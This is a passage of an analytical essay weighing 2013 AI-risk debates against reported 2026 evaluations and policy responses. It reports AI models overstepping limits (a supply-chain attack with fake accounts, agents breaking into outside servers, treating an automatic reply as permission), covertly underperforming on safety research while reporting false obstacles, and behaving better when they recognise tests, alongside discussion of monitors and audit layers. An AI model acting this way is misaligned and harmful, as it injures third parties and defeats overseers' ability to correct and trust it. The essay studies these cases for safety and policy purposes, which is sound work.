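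METR had also pointed to limited capabilities a year earlier, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that two older models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, posed very little risk of sabotage. That reason weakens with every new model. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe by automating AI research, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for that danger.

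METR judged that the risk in July was low because the model was too weak to cause a catastrophe. Such a model won't cause one whether alignment is easy or nearly impossible, so the low risk is hardly any evidence about how hard alignment is.

### The July incident at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, has more direct evidence of how models behave when they are free to act. In July 2026 it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, giving them live internet access and switching off some safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* found that an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of those runs.

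Mythos 5 behaved worst. After failing at its assigned task, it tried to plant malicious code in software that other people rely on, which is known as a supply-chain attack. It submitted the code to a real project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The attack failed, and AISI (2026) says nobody was harmed.

AISI and Anthropic then replayed the situation in simulation. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic restarted the run from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. AISI rewrote the model's summary of its progress to say that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that this did not lower the rate of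 attack. The model often justified its actions by wrongly concluding that the people were simulated, and it never mistook simulated people for real ones.

In AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, it said that doing so would harm real people. It could identify the harm but often attacked anyway. That looks like a failure of training, which supports the engineering view of present misbehaviour, though Wei Dai was worried about far harder moral questions than whether to deceive a stranger.

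The incident also bears on whether safety carries over. AISI later tested three OpenAI models in a simulation, with the filters against cyberattacks switched off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-5.5 never completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed one in 6.3% of runs and the more capable GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first, and an automatic reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted that the reply was probably automatic.

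Results from three models at one company do not prove that stronger models behave worse, and newer Claude models attacked less than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) explains that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. If better training caused the improvement, developers found a fault and fixed it, as Shulman expected. But the improvement may disappear outside tests if the newer models had only become better at noticing when they were being tested.

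### Why good behaviour persuades only one side

A calculation with invented figures shows why two reasonable people can watch the same models and draw different conclusions. Both start by giving a 50% chance that present methods will keep much stronger AI safe. If those methods were going to fail later, the gradualist would expect them to be causing visible trouble already, while the pessimist would expect them to look fine until it was too late.

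| | Gradualist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that today's models behave well if the methods will work | 90% | 90% |
| Chance that today's models behave well if the methods will fail | 30% | 85% |
| Confidence in the methods after good behaviour | 75% | 51% |
| Confidence in the methods after bad behaviour | 12.5% | 40% |

Bayes' rule gives the last two rows. For the gradualist, good behaviour is three times as likely if the methods work as if they don't, so observing it raises even odds that they work to 3 to 1, or 75%. For the pessimist the ratio is only 90 to 85, so observing good behaviour barely changes the estimate.

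Many pessimists would accept being called stubborn here, and on these assumptions they would be right to. The bottom row is a bigger problem for gradualists, because anyone who finds good behaviour very reassuring should also find bad behaviour very alarming. The 2026 incidents should therefore have changed the hopeful side's estimates much more than those of Yudkowsky's side. A gradualist who counts every clean test as progress and dismisses every attack as an oddity of the test is making a mistake. Pessimists would also be wrong to treat the incidents as proof, because they expected bad behaviour only slightly more often from methods that will fail than from methods that will work.

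Test awareness reduces what the gradualist can learn from good behaviour. Suppose that models recognise half of all tests and always behave well when they do. The chance of good behaviour is then 95% if the methods will work and 65% if they will fail, so a clean result raises the gradualist's confidence only to 59%. Bad behaviour remains informative, which is why Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat it as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the test as a simulation.

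Yudkowsky thinks people should become more pessimistic without waiting for any of this evidence. He wrote in 2022 that young researchers in many fields start with a brilliant theory and become cynical veterans after it fails. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop on AI, for example, hoped that one summer's work would produce a significant advance on language, abstraction or self-improvement. Yudkowsky argued that safety researchers should adopt the veterans' view now, because a fatal failure would leave no veterans. This is good advice for anyone who can foresee being disappointed. But it relies on how similar projects usually turn out, and he had resisted that kind of reasoning in 2013 when Shulman applied it to MIRI.

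### Machine proofs and verified software

Shulman's hope that early AIs could do much of the safety work is the easiest of these claims to check in 2026. He wanted to start with small tasks, such as proving lemmas. Wei Dai expected these AIs to be better at technical problems than philosophical ones.

Shulman was far too modest about the proofs. A commenter in the same 2013 thread had used the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, to show how far theory lags behind practice. Engineers relied on the equations every day, but nobody could prove whether their solutions always stay well behaved. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the solutions can break down under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, or roughly a hundred years of continuous work in total. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November,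 made with Claude and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

One could still doubt that the AIs had the important ideas. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up its Navier–Stokes method after hearing of unpublished work he had done with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. There is less reason for doubt about 3-SAT, a famous logic problem, because Anthropic reports that a Claude model found the core of a surprisingly fast algorithm for it with no human input.

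The commenter's other example was bug-free software. Verifying the core of one operating system, seL4, had taken 20 person-years of expert work. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after repairing bugs it had found. So theory no longer has to lag decades behind practice, at least where somebody can state exactly what to prove. The labour of writing proofs would be much less of an obstacle today to the provable safety MIRI once hoped for.

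Deciding what to prove would still be hard. For one set of libraries, the theorem is that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a fixed size. Nobody can write down a comparable statement that an AI will not deceive its users, and MIRI failed to find one for an AI that accepts correction. Correct code also doesn't guarantee a safe laboratory, because a proof about memory errors doesn't prevent mistakes in how people set up tests. Help Net Security describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations during Anthropic's own tests, after somebody had misconfigured a testing environment and left it open to the internet.

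The proofs do refute one simple argument, that people can never trust work they could not have done themselves, because a proof checker can verify a proof regardless of who wrote it or why. But Yudkowsky's own claim was narrower, and a theorem about fluids doesn't affect it. He argued that no plan for action in the real world could be both powerful enough to save the world and simple enough for people to check beforehand.

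Wei Dai's forecast has held up well so far, although nobody has a good measure of philosophical ability. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on work that people can verify and on open-ended work. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, report a similar caution from METR that the acceleration it estimated at Anthropic may apply only to "well specified tasks" that a computer can grade. Much of AI development consists of such tasks, but less of safety research does, because its hardest part is often deciding what to measure.

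### When the assistant does worse at safety work

Shulman's plan also requires the AIs to try to do safety research well. OpenAI's researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra was adding needless preliminary steps to safety tasks, abandoning solutions that worked, and reporting obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself. They then wrote matched coding tasks and described some as safety research and others as capabilities work. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* that the model met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria when it thought it was doing safety research, and about 16% otherwise.

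In most sessions where researchers noticed the problem, the chain of thought showed no obvious decision to do badly, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment. Telling the model to be careful made the gap 50% larger. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed no such gap.

Marcus Williams of OpenAI said there was no evidence that the model was acting strategically. He thought it more simply treated the tasks as suspicious but avoided refusing openly. That explanation is plausible, since safety research often involves building deceptive models or writing attacks, and it would make the problem much less sinister. But Williams also said the effect slows safety research whatever the motive. Soares called the behaviour the sort of surprise that shows developers have no idea what is going on inside the model, and a sign that it is "time to back off".

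The finding makes Wei Dai's worry measurable. He had expected AI to help less with safety because safety is harder, but here the model did about three-eighths less when it believed the work was for safety, even though the tasks were otherwise the same. Shulman's proposal to have AIs check one another, with random checks by people, would work best on tasks like proofs, where bad work is easy to recognise. It would work less well against an assistant that quietly delivers mediocre research, because honest effort often produces mediocre research too.

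OpenAI can now remove the gap through training, and a gradualist would count that as the system working. But Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that training against a detector of bad thoughts produces some better thoughts and some bad ones that are harder to detect. A later model with no gap would fit either account, unless researchers could also tell why the gap had closed.

### What would change their minds

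In 2013 Wei Dai conceded a weak point in his own argument, that it might be impossible to build even a moderately superhuman AI without giving it a human level of philosophical ability. If the AIs that now prove famous theorems turned out to be equally good at philosophy, he would have to give up much of his case. But philosophers, who seldom agree, would have to judge whether the AIs were that good.

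Shulman said his approach depended on coordination and on how much early models speed up safety work. If AI speeds up capability research much more than safety research, his estimate should fall. OpenAI's matched tasks are a first attempt to measure such a difference, though they cover only one model and one type of work.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* claims that the risk is low, but lists ways the company could be wrong. Models may have stronger hidden abilities than it believes, they may recognise tests more often than it can detect, and their abilities or tendencies may change suddenly as they grow. Evidence for any of these would undermine the claim, and the findings on test awareness already provide some.

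It is harder to say what would reassure Yudkowsky, because he thinks a dangerous AI would also behave well. But his list contains two claims that could be proved wrong. He wrote that there is no known way to give a system a chosen inner goal, or even to verify that it has one. A reliable method of doing either would remove one of his main reasons for pessimism. He also wrote that no AI too weak to be dangerous could perform a task that would stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. Someone could refute this by naming such a task, without building anything.

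## Whether governments and AI companies respond competently

A method of making AI safe helps only if the people who build and govern AI use it. In 2013 Muehlhauser asked whether the world's "elites", meaning its most powerful decision-makers, would "navigate the creation of AI just fine" without the special efforts that people like Yudkowsky and Bostrom thought necessary. In *Elites and AI* he answered "probably not", though he thought the question deserved more study.

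Muehlhauser had already written out a case for the opposite answer. He credited its structure to Shulman, but neither of them necessarily endorsed the details.

### The argument for hope

The argument is that leaders will notice that AI is becoming dangerous, that they will act, and that their actions will be enough.

The case for noticing is the one already described, that AI improves gradually enough for people to see it coming.

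Governments have dealt with the danger from asteroids and spent heavily on climate change, which is some evidence that they would also act on AI risk. Self-interest should help more with AI than with climate change, because a selfish leader can ignore a flood in a distant country but not a machine that might kill everyone.

Governments and AI companies might respond adequately for several reasons. Leaders can find good advice by using simple signs of expertise, such as a Nobel Prize. The easiest AIs to build may be ones whose tendency to act on their own is easy to adjust. Early AIs could help with safety research, and countries might avoid an arms race.

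Muehlhauser worried that warning signals might not appear, that elites often fail to act despite plenty of warning, and that their safety measures would probably be insufficient.

Two people can agree on how likely leaders are to notice a danger and act on it, but still disagree about how likely the response is to be good. Suppose both give a 90% chance that leaders notice the danger and an 80% chance that they then act. If one thinks the measures have a 75% chance of being adequate and the other thinks 10%, the first puts the chance of a good response at 54% and the second at about 7%. News of another law or summit won't bring their estimates much closer, because both already expected leaders to do something.

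How well governments and companies respond also affects how much a small safety team can achieve. Suppose the team has a 20% chance of solving the problem. If leaders respond badly, catastrophe might be 90% likely without the team's work, but there might be only a 10% chance that anyone uses its solution, so the team lowers the risk by 1.8 percentage points. If leaders respond well, those figures might be 10% and 90%, and the reduction is again 1.8 points. If the response is mixed and both figures are 50%, the team lowers the risk by five points. The case for a programme like MIRI's therefore depends on leaders responding badly enough to leave a serious risk of catastrophe, but well enough that they might use the team's work.

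### When caution means losing a race

One reader disputed Muehlhauser's point about self-interest, arguing that a company that delays its AI bears all the losses from waiting while everyone shares the benefit, which is the same problem as with climate change. Anna Salamon was more hopeful. *Elites and AI* quotes her as saying that somebody would have benefited if Germany had built the atomic bomb first and taken over the world, but nobody benefits from an AI that kills everyone. Both can be right, because each step towards the final disaster may benefit whoever takes it, even though everyone loses from the disaster itself.

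The economist James Miller described this as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Imagine two countries that can each build superhuman AI slowly or quickly. For illustration, say winning is worth 100 to a country, losing to its rival is worth 20, and destruction is worth nothing. The chance of destruction is 10% if both go slowly, 25% if one races and 40% if both race. A country that races against a slow rival wins nine times out of ten, and otherwise the odds are even. A country can then expect:

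| | Rival goes slowly | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **It goes slowly** | 54 | 21 |
| **It races** | 69 | 36 |

Racing is better whatever the rival does, so both race and get 36, when both could have had 54.

The economist Robin Hanson replied that Miller's analysis was only as useful as its assumptions, which he found extreme. He didn't explain why, but changing one assumption shows how much they matter. If losing to the rival is worth 80 instead of 20, going slowly scores 81 against a slow rival and 61.5 against a fast one, while racing scores 73.5 and 54. Caution is now better in both cases, although the technology and the danger are the same. The choice depends on how much each side fears the other's victory, so anything that reassures a rival about what losing would mean also improves safety.

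Miller had a bleaker argument about private investors. He imagined a gambler considering a horse with poor odds, who reads in the small print that the world will end if the horse loses. The gambler should then bet everything, because if he loses, the money won't matter. Investors now have a similar offer. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Anthropic's leaked share prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Few buyers probably reason like Miller's gambler, but share prices can do little to discourage companies from risking an outcome that would leave no shareholders.

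### Crises that policymakers have faced before

In 2013 MIRI asked Jonah Sinick, a former GiveWell researcher, to find out how policymakers had handled problems comparable to AGI. MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013) lists six features that would make a past case informative. The table applies them to the two cases Sinick examined most fully.

| Feature of AGI | 2008 financial crisis | Eradication of smallpox |
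|---|---|---|
| The threat arrives at a hard-to-predict time | Yes | No, the disease was thousands of years old |
| The world has little experience of it | Partly, since earlier crises were milder | Partly, since some countries had already got rid of it |
| Success needs difficult global coordination | Mostly national | Yes, but of a different kind |
| Success needs careful work in advance | Unclear | Yes, but people had done most of it already |
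| Policymakers have strong personal reasons to succeed | Moderate, mainly their reputations | Moderate, since success would save their countries money |
| Failure is a global disaster | Much smaller, but still very large | About two million deaths a year by 1966 |

The eradication of smallpox was a famous success, but smallpox differed from AGI in the ways that matter most. Doctors understood the disease and had a vaccine, and nobody gained from keeping it. The United States had no smallpox in 1968 but was still spending about $100 million a year on routine vaccination, so it had a financial reason to help eradicate the disease.

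The financial crisis is a better comparison and a more worrying one. It cost Americans alone about $13 trillion, and many of the people who could have prevented it were among those it hurt. The regulator Brooksley Born had objected to excessive borrowing, but Lawrence Summers and other senior officials ignored her. No agency was responsible for some of the other risks, so officials could assume that somebody else was dealing with them. Sinick called these failures "a small but significant challenge" to the view that policymakers will handle AI well. His evidence came mostly from one book, by Alan Blinder, a former vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve, so "small" seems right. But the crisis does weaken the argument from self-interest, because people failed to prevent something that was plainly bad for them.

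Climate change is weaker evidence about how governments and companies will respond to AI than people in these arguments usually assume. Scientists raised the possibility of climate change in the early 1970s, when they were still unsure whether pollution would warm or cool the planet, and had reached a strong consensus by 2001, so recognising the problem alone took about thirty years. But MIRI pointed out that most of the harm would fall on poor people in poor countries, not on policymakers. A leader who neglects climate change might still take AI seriously.

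One of Muehlhauser's readers suggested a comparison that I find more useful than any of these. When scientists discovered that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans, were damaging the ozone layer, governments could ban them at fairly low cost. The remedy for carbon dioxide is equally obvious but costs far more. Sinick thought CFCs might be a global problem that policymakers solved surprisingly fast, though people dispute whether they were fast enough. Asteroids are similar, because governments can search for them cheaply and without falling behind other countries. If the cost of the remedy determines how quickly leaders act, I would expect them to take cheap precautions against AI quickly and put off expensive ones, however well they understand the danger.

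Both sides also cite the history of nuclear weapons as evidence. Sinick, who was optimistic, pointed out that countries had used only two in war, although more than 10,000 existed. But he also thought policymakers had made many poor decisions before and during the Cuban missile crisis. He counted even a 1% chance of the crisis ending in all-out nuclear war as evidence against leaders' competence, because they had every personal reason to avoid such a war. On biological weapons, Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, admired the United States for giving them up without asking for anything in return.

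A long peace is also weaker evidence of competence than it seems. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% every year, the world would still have had a 45% chance of avoiding one for eighty years. The record is evidence against very high annual risks, but it doesn't show whether leaders were competent or moderately lucky.

The Manhattan Project is a better precedent for companies. Some of its physicists wondered whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and before testing the bomb they calculated that it would not. The formal report is dated August 1946, a year after Hiroshima. The builders were therefore checking their own work, in secret, during a war. Until recently, AI companies also largely checked their own work, and much of what governments did in 2026 was meant to have outsiders check it too.

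### How leaders took notice in 2026

The US government was not worried about AI at the start of 2026. In February, the head of the White House science office told a summit in New Delhi that the United States rejected global governance of AI (White House, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). The first summit in the series, held in Britain in 2023, had concentrated on safety, but MeriTalk reported that the New Delhi declaration emphasised "industry-led voluntary measures".

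In May President Trump postponed signing an order on AI oversight because of concerns about the policy. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* that Trump signed a similar order on 2 June, less than two weeks later. That order led to a voluntary framework for government reviews of the most advanced models, which the administration kept confidential. In September a group of advocates asked the president to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

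The danger became much easier to see in July, when OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. That month more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories, some of them senior executives, signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if it ever became necessary, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). In *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, Congressman Josh Gottheimer supported them and cited the break-ins in calling for mandatory rules.

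Trump's statements changed direction more than once. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Fifteen days later he signed a safety agreement with the heads of the largest AI companies. In early November Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China. Later that month he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

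These statements are less contradictory than they look. He accepted precautions that cost little and rejected any that might slow American companies. This is roughly what one would expect from the comparison with CFCs.

### What the companies promised the White House

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI). Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president welcomed the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

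The companies promised four layers of checks, which Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes:

- technical controls on their models, including monitoring for dangerous abilities and for attempts to break into other systems
- an internal team that tests whether those controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator that tests them again
- an independent committee of the board that receives the results and makes sure somebody fixes the problems

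The design is sensible because a mistake that gets past one group may not get past the next, and the board hears from an outsider as well as from its own staff. But the layers only help much if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of the three groups has a 70% chance of catching a serious problem. If they work independently, all three will miss it less than 3% of the time. If they all rely on the same tests and a model has learned to recognise those tests, all three could miss it 30% of the time. The government appoints no auditor and prescribes no testing method, so the companies will largely decide how independent the checks are.

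On 3 December the White House and the companies set deadlines. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that by 31 December each company will form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. The companies committed to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They made a softer promise that they "will aim" to have a board committee meet by the same day to review compliance.

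People who signed or supported the accord agree that the government noticed and acted, but they already disagree about whether the accord is adequate. Basu reports that Dario Amodei, by then Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

The companies also promised that their models would not gain access to other people's systems in unexpected ways, which closely matches what happened in the Hugging Face break-in. It is reasonable to address that kind of failure first, but the next one may be different. In a discussion of *Lessons from the Iraq War for AI policy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant warns that governments may respond to a shock in ways that go well beyond the original event, and may choose bad policies or carry out good ones badly. Another participant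 would invest in detailed plans for responding to such a shock, because few good ones exist. A government without a plan will probably adopt whatever is ready and cheap.

### What state laws can check

State governments have gone further than the White House by making some duties compulsory. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 before signing SB 53 in September 2025, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Under SB 53, developers of the most advanced models must publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. New York and Illinois then passed similar laws, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes.

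California's *SB 53* requires large developers to send the state's emergency office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of their models. An intelligence explosion would probably begin inside a company, so this requirement may let state officials learn about a danger that the public can't see. They will still depend on the company's own assessment, and they will need the expertise to understand it and the power to act on it.

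Neither California nor New York has a clear way to check that developers follow their own plans, according to the law firm Akerman. Illinois will require annual independent audits of developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Its attorney general can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Even a $3 million fine is less than 0.6% of annual revenue for any company that needs an audit. A fine of that size is unlikely to make a company delay a valuable model, though bad publicity might.

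The audits are also limited, because an auditor can find that a developer followed its safety plan even if the plan would not prevent a catastrophe. Akerman compares the Illinois approach to securities law, under which a company must tell investors the truth but may sell them a bad investment. The law is therefore useful when a developer breaks its promises, but much less useful when nobody knows what an adequate plan would be.

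The bigger problem is timing, because Illinois's audit requirement does not begin until January 2028. Kokotajlo's group now expects AI to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. If so, the state will start checking companies' plans after the checks would have been most valuable. But a 2028 start may be early enough to matter if Kapoor and colleagues are right that organisations change slowly.

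The politicians behind these laws share the worry about timing. Bores, Gounardes and colleagues wrote in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (3 September 2026) that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. They asked the laboratories to immediately negotiate a shared limit on their pace and let outsiders verify it. They didn't consider this a substitute for laws, but they thought such coordination was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe. Legislators rarely say this about a danger they have just legislated against, and their statement is better evidence of the laws' limits than a critic's opinion would be.

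In July, the European Union postponed the duties in its AI Act for "high-risk" systems to December 2027 and August 2028, The National Law Review reported. These duties mostly concern AI in settings such as hiring, credit and education, so the delay is a bad sign for people worried about careless use of AI, but only weak evidence about how Europe would handle a system that its makers could not control.

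### Agreement between rivals

Verified limits on the pace of development would be an expensive precaution, and so far nobody has agreed to any. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes leaders of American laboratories who think they may soon need to slow down but can't risk doing it alone. They face the same problem as the countries in Miller's table. This also explains why employees asked the government for help, since a government can force every domestic company to slow down together.

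Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in November and agreed that it needed safety measures, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, but Trump gave no details. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that neither government put this in a written statement after the talks.

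Even a vague conversation might help a little. In the invented example, each country's best choice changed from racing to waiting once it was less afraid of losing, and talking is one way to reduce that fear. But a country that can't check whether its rival has slowed down has good reason to keep going, and nobody has announced a way to check. The treaty that MIRI proposes would need inspections for this reason.

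Democrats won both houses of the US Congress in the November elections and take control in January 2027. The publication Transformer judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although AI had decided few contests outside some local races. Trump would still have to sign any such legislation, or enough Republicans would have to help override his veto.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

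The accord depends on people inside a company being willing to tell outsiders what has gone wrong. At the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, whose work involved telling outsiders about such problems.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, which investigated the Hugging Face break-in and published a detailed report in August. He wrote that OpenAI told him, without details or anything in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job, and he believed he was really fired for spending months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking secrets, which he denied, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends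 firing of 3 AI safety researchers*. In a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, the three fired researchers wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything, as Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports.

OpenAI gave a different account, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company's research leaders said a thorough investigation had found clear violations of its rules on sensitive information, including a serious breach of trust that the letter left out. They said OpenAI had never fired anyone for raising concerns and was about to sign contracts with outside safety assessors who would work inside the company.

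Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not said what the additional breach was. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, found that most people outside the company who discussed the case believed the researchers, which reflects OpenAI's reputation more than what happened. He also argued that, whoever was right, the company would lose trust and employees would speak less freely. I think this is the most important point for judging the accord. Employees who don't know what is allowed will tell an auditor less, even if OpenAI's rules were reasonable and the three researchers broke them.

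A New York Times investigation that Basu describes is more damaging to OpenAI, if it is accurate. It found that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. If so, staff noticed the danger and leaders failed to act, as Summers had failed to act on Born's warning.

### The cryptography warning

Companies did much better in a case that became public in December. In a joint statement on the 5th, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Both companies promptly told the US government, restricted access to the findings and consulted officials about what to make public. They did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods.

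They also brought forward the replacement of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. The newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to resist attacks by quantum computers, use different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public.

Everything in the argument for hope happened in this case. Anthropic and OpenAI looked for a dangerous ability before releasing their models, found one, told the right people and started to fix the problem, and they cooperated despite being fierce competitors. The government also acted, but less consistently. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that on 2 December the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The same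 day, the agency and two other federal bodies issued a notice that described no immediate and widespread threat. Both can be true, since a threat can be serious without being immediate, but readers had to work that out themselves.

It was also a fairly easy test, because the replacement standards already existed, nobody falls behind competitors by adopting them, and the companies needed the protection themselves. The case resembles CFCs in these respects. It is good evidence that AI companies can notice a danger and cooperate on a remedy that does them little harm, but much weaker evidence that they would hold back a profitable model. Neither company has announced that it will slow down its research because of what the models found.

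### Two readings of the same year

An optimist can point to how much changed in a few months. By the end of 2026, the American and Chinese presidents had discussed the danger from AI, three states had passed laws about it, and six companies had agreed to outside audits less than three months after OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face break-in. Governments rarely move that fast on a new technology. In 2013, Yudkowsky had thought politicians would not understand the danger, while Christiano had expected governments and researchers to become more concerned as AGI came visibly closer. Christiano also expected companies to have strong commercial reasons to control their systems.

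A pessimist can accept all of these facts and still argue that leaders reacted only after AI agents had attacked real companies, and then mostly asked those agents' makers to supervise themselves. This reading fits Wei Dai's prediction, also from 2013, that mainstream elites might make "a last-minute scramble" to slow AI down and find ways to control it, probably too late.

Christiano and Wei Dai both expected leaders to react, so the reaction gives little reason to favour one view over the other. It is mainly evidence against the simpler view that leaders would never take the danger seriously, and some forecasters lowered their estimates of the risk once policymakers took notice. Whether the response is adequate remains almost as uncertain as it was in 2013.

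Some of the coming deadlines won't help much either. Both sides should expect the companies to hire auditors by 31 December, because hiring an auditor is cheap and missing the date would be embarrassing. The two sides differ about events that would cost somebody a lot:

| Event | An optimist expects | A pessimist expects |
|---|---|---|
| An auditor finds a serious fault shortly before a release | The company delays the release | The release goes ahead with a promise to fix the fault |
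| OpenAI brings in outside assessors | They see sensitive findings and can publish criticism | Their contracts limit what they can see or say |
| The new Congress takes up AI in 2027 | It passes binding rules that become law | Voluntary promises remain the main federal safeguard |
| AI research comes close to full automation | The laboratories agree on a pace that outsiders can verify | Each laboratory waits for the others to slow down first |
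| The United States and China continue their talks | They sign a written agreement with some form of inspection | They announce shared principles and keep racing |

Each of these could still happen too late to help. A treaty with inspections in 2030 would be an impressive achievement if humans are still doing most AI research then. If Kokotajlo's group is right that AI will take over most of that research in 2027, the same treaty would be the late scramble that Wei Dai predicted.

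## Whether the answers cluster, and what studies of disagreement found

How well governments respond to AI seems to have little to do with how productive a few mathematicians are, or with how hard AGI is to build. Someone working through Shulman's list might therefore expect some answers to favour MIRI and others to count against it. In *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, Shulman complained that Yudkowsky's answers didn't vary like this. He accepted that some of the questions were connected, but wrote that Yudkowsky's opinions were "systematically firmly in the direction of greater personal impact", while other people's were more mixed. He had noticed the same thing at a meeting with Christiano and others, where they tried to work through the questions to reach an estimate.

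Suppose six questions each have one answer that favours MIRI and one that doesn't. If a person flips a coin for each, the chance that all six answers favour MIRI is 1 in 64. If anything, the real chance is lower, because the favourable answer is often in the middle of a range, as it is for the date of AGI.

Yudkowsky's replies dealt with other parts of Shulman's comment, so nobody in the thread settled why his answers clustered. He may have been biased, the answers may have had a common cause, or anyone who founds an institute like MIRI may have answers like these. How far other people should trust the estimate depends on which explanation is right.

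### Bias in either direction

Small biases in the same direction compound when probabilities are multiplied. If wishful thinking makes each of six probabilities a fifth too high, their product is about three times too high, so an estimate of 10% should have been about 3%. None of the six answers would look unreasonable by itself, which is a good reason to look at the pattern of answers, as Shulman did.

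Shulman admitted that someone could reverse the accusation and say that he, Christiano, Bostrom and the AI experts whom Bostrom's institute had surveyed were all biased towards "normalcy, respectability and conservatism". If that bias made each of six answers a fifth too low, their product would be only about a quarter of the right figure. He still found it hard to believe that the answers to so many largely separate questions would all happen to support one person's importance.

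When Yudkowsky lost faith in MIRI's main research project in 2020, he kept his low opinion of developers and of other people's safety work, although it no longer made MIRI's research look valuable. This is some evidence that he hadn't chosen his answers simply to make his own research look important, because he should then have revised several of them. However, the same opinions do make MIRI's warnings look valuable.

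If an estimate may be biased, it is better to get answers from people who gain nothing from them than to divide the estimate by, say, three, since nobody knows how large the bias is. Shulman's proposed jury would have provided such answers about the quality of MIRI's research, but most of the questions on his list are about the world outside MIRI.

### One premise behind several answers

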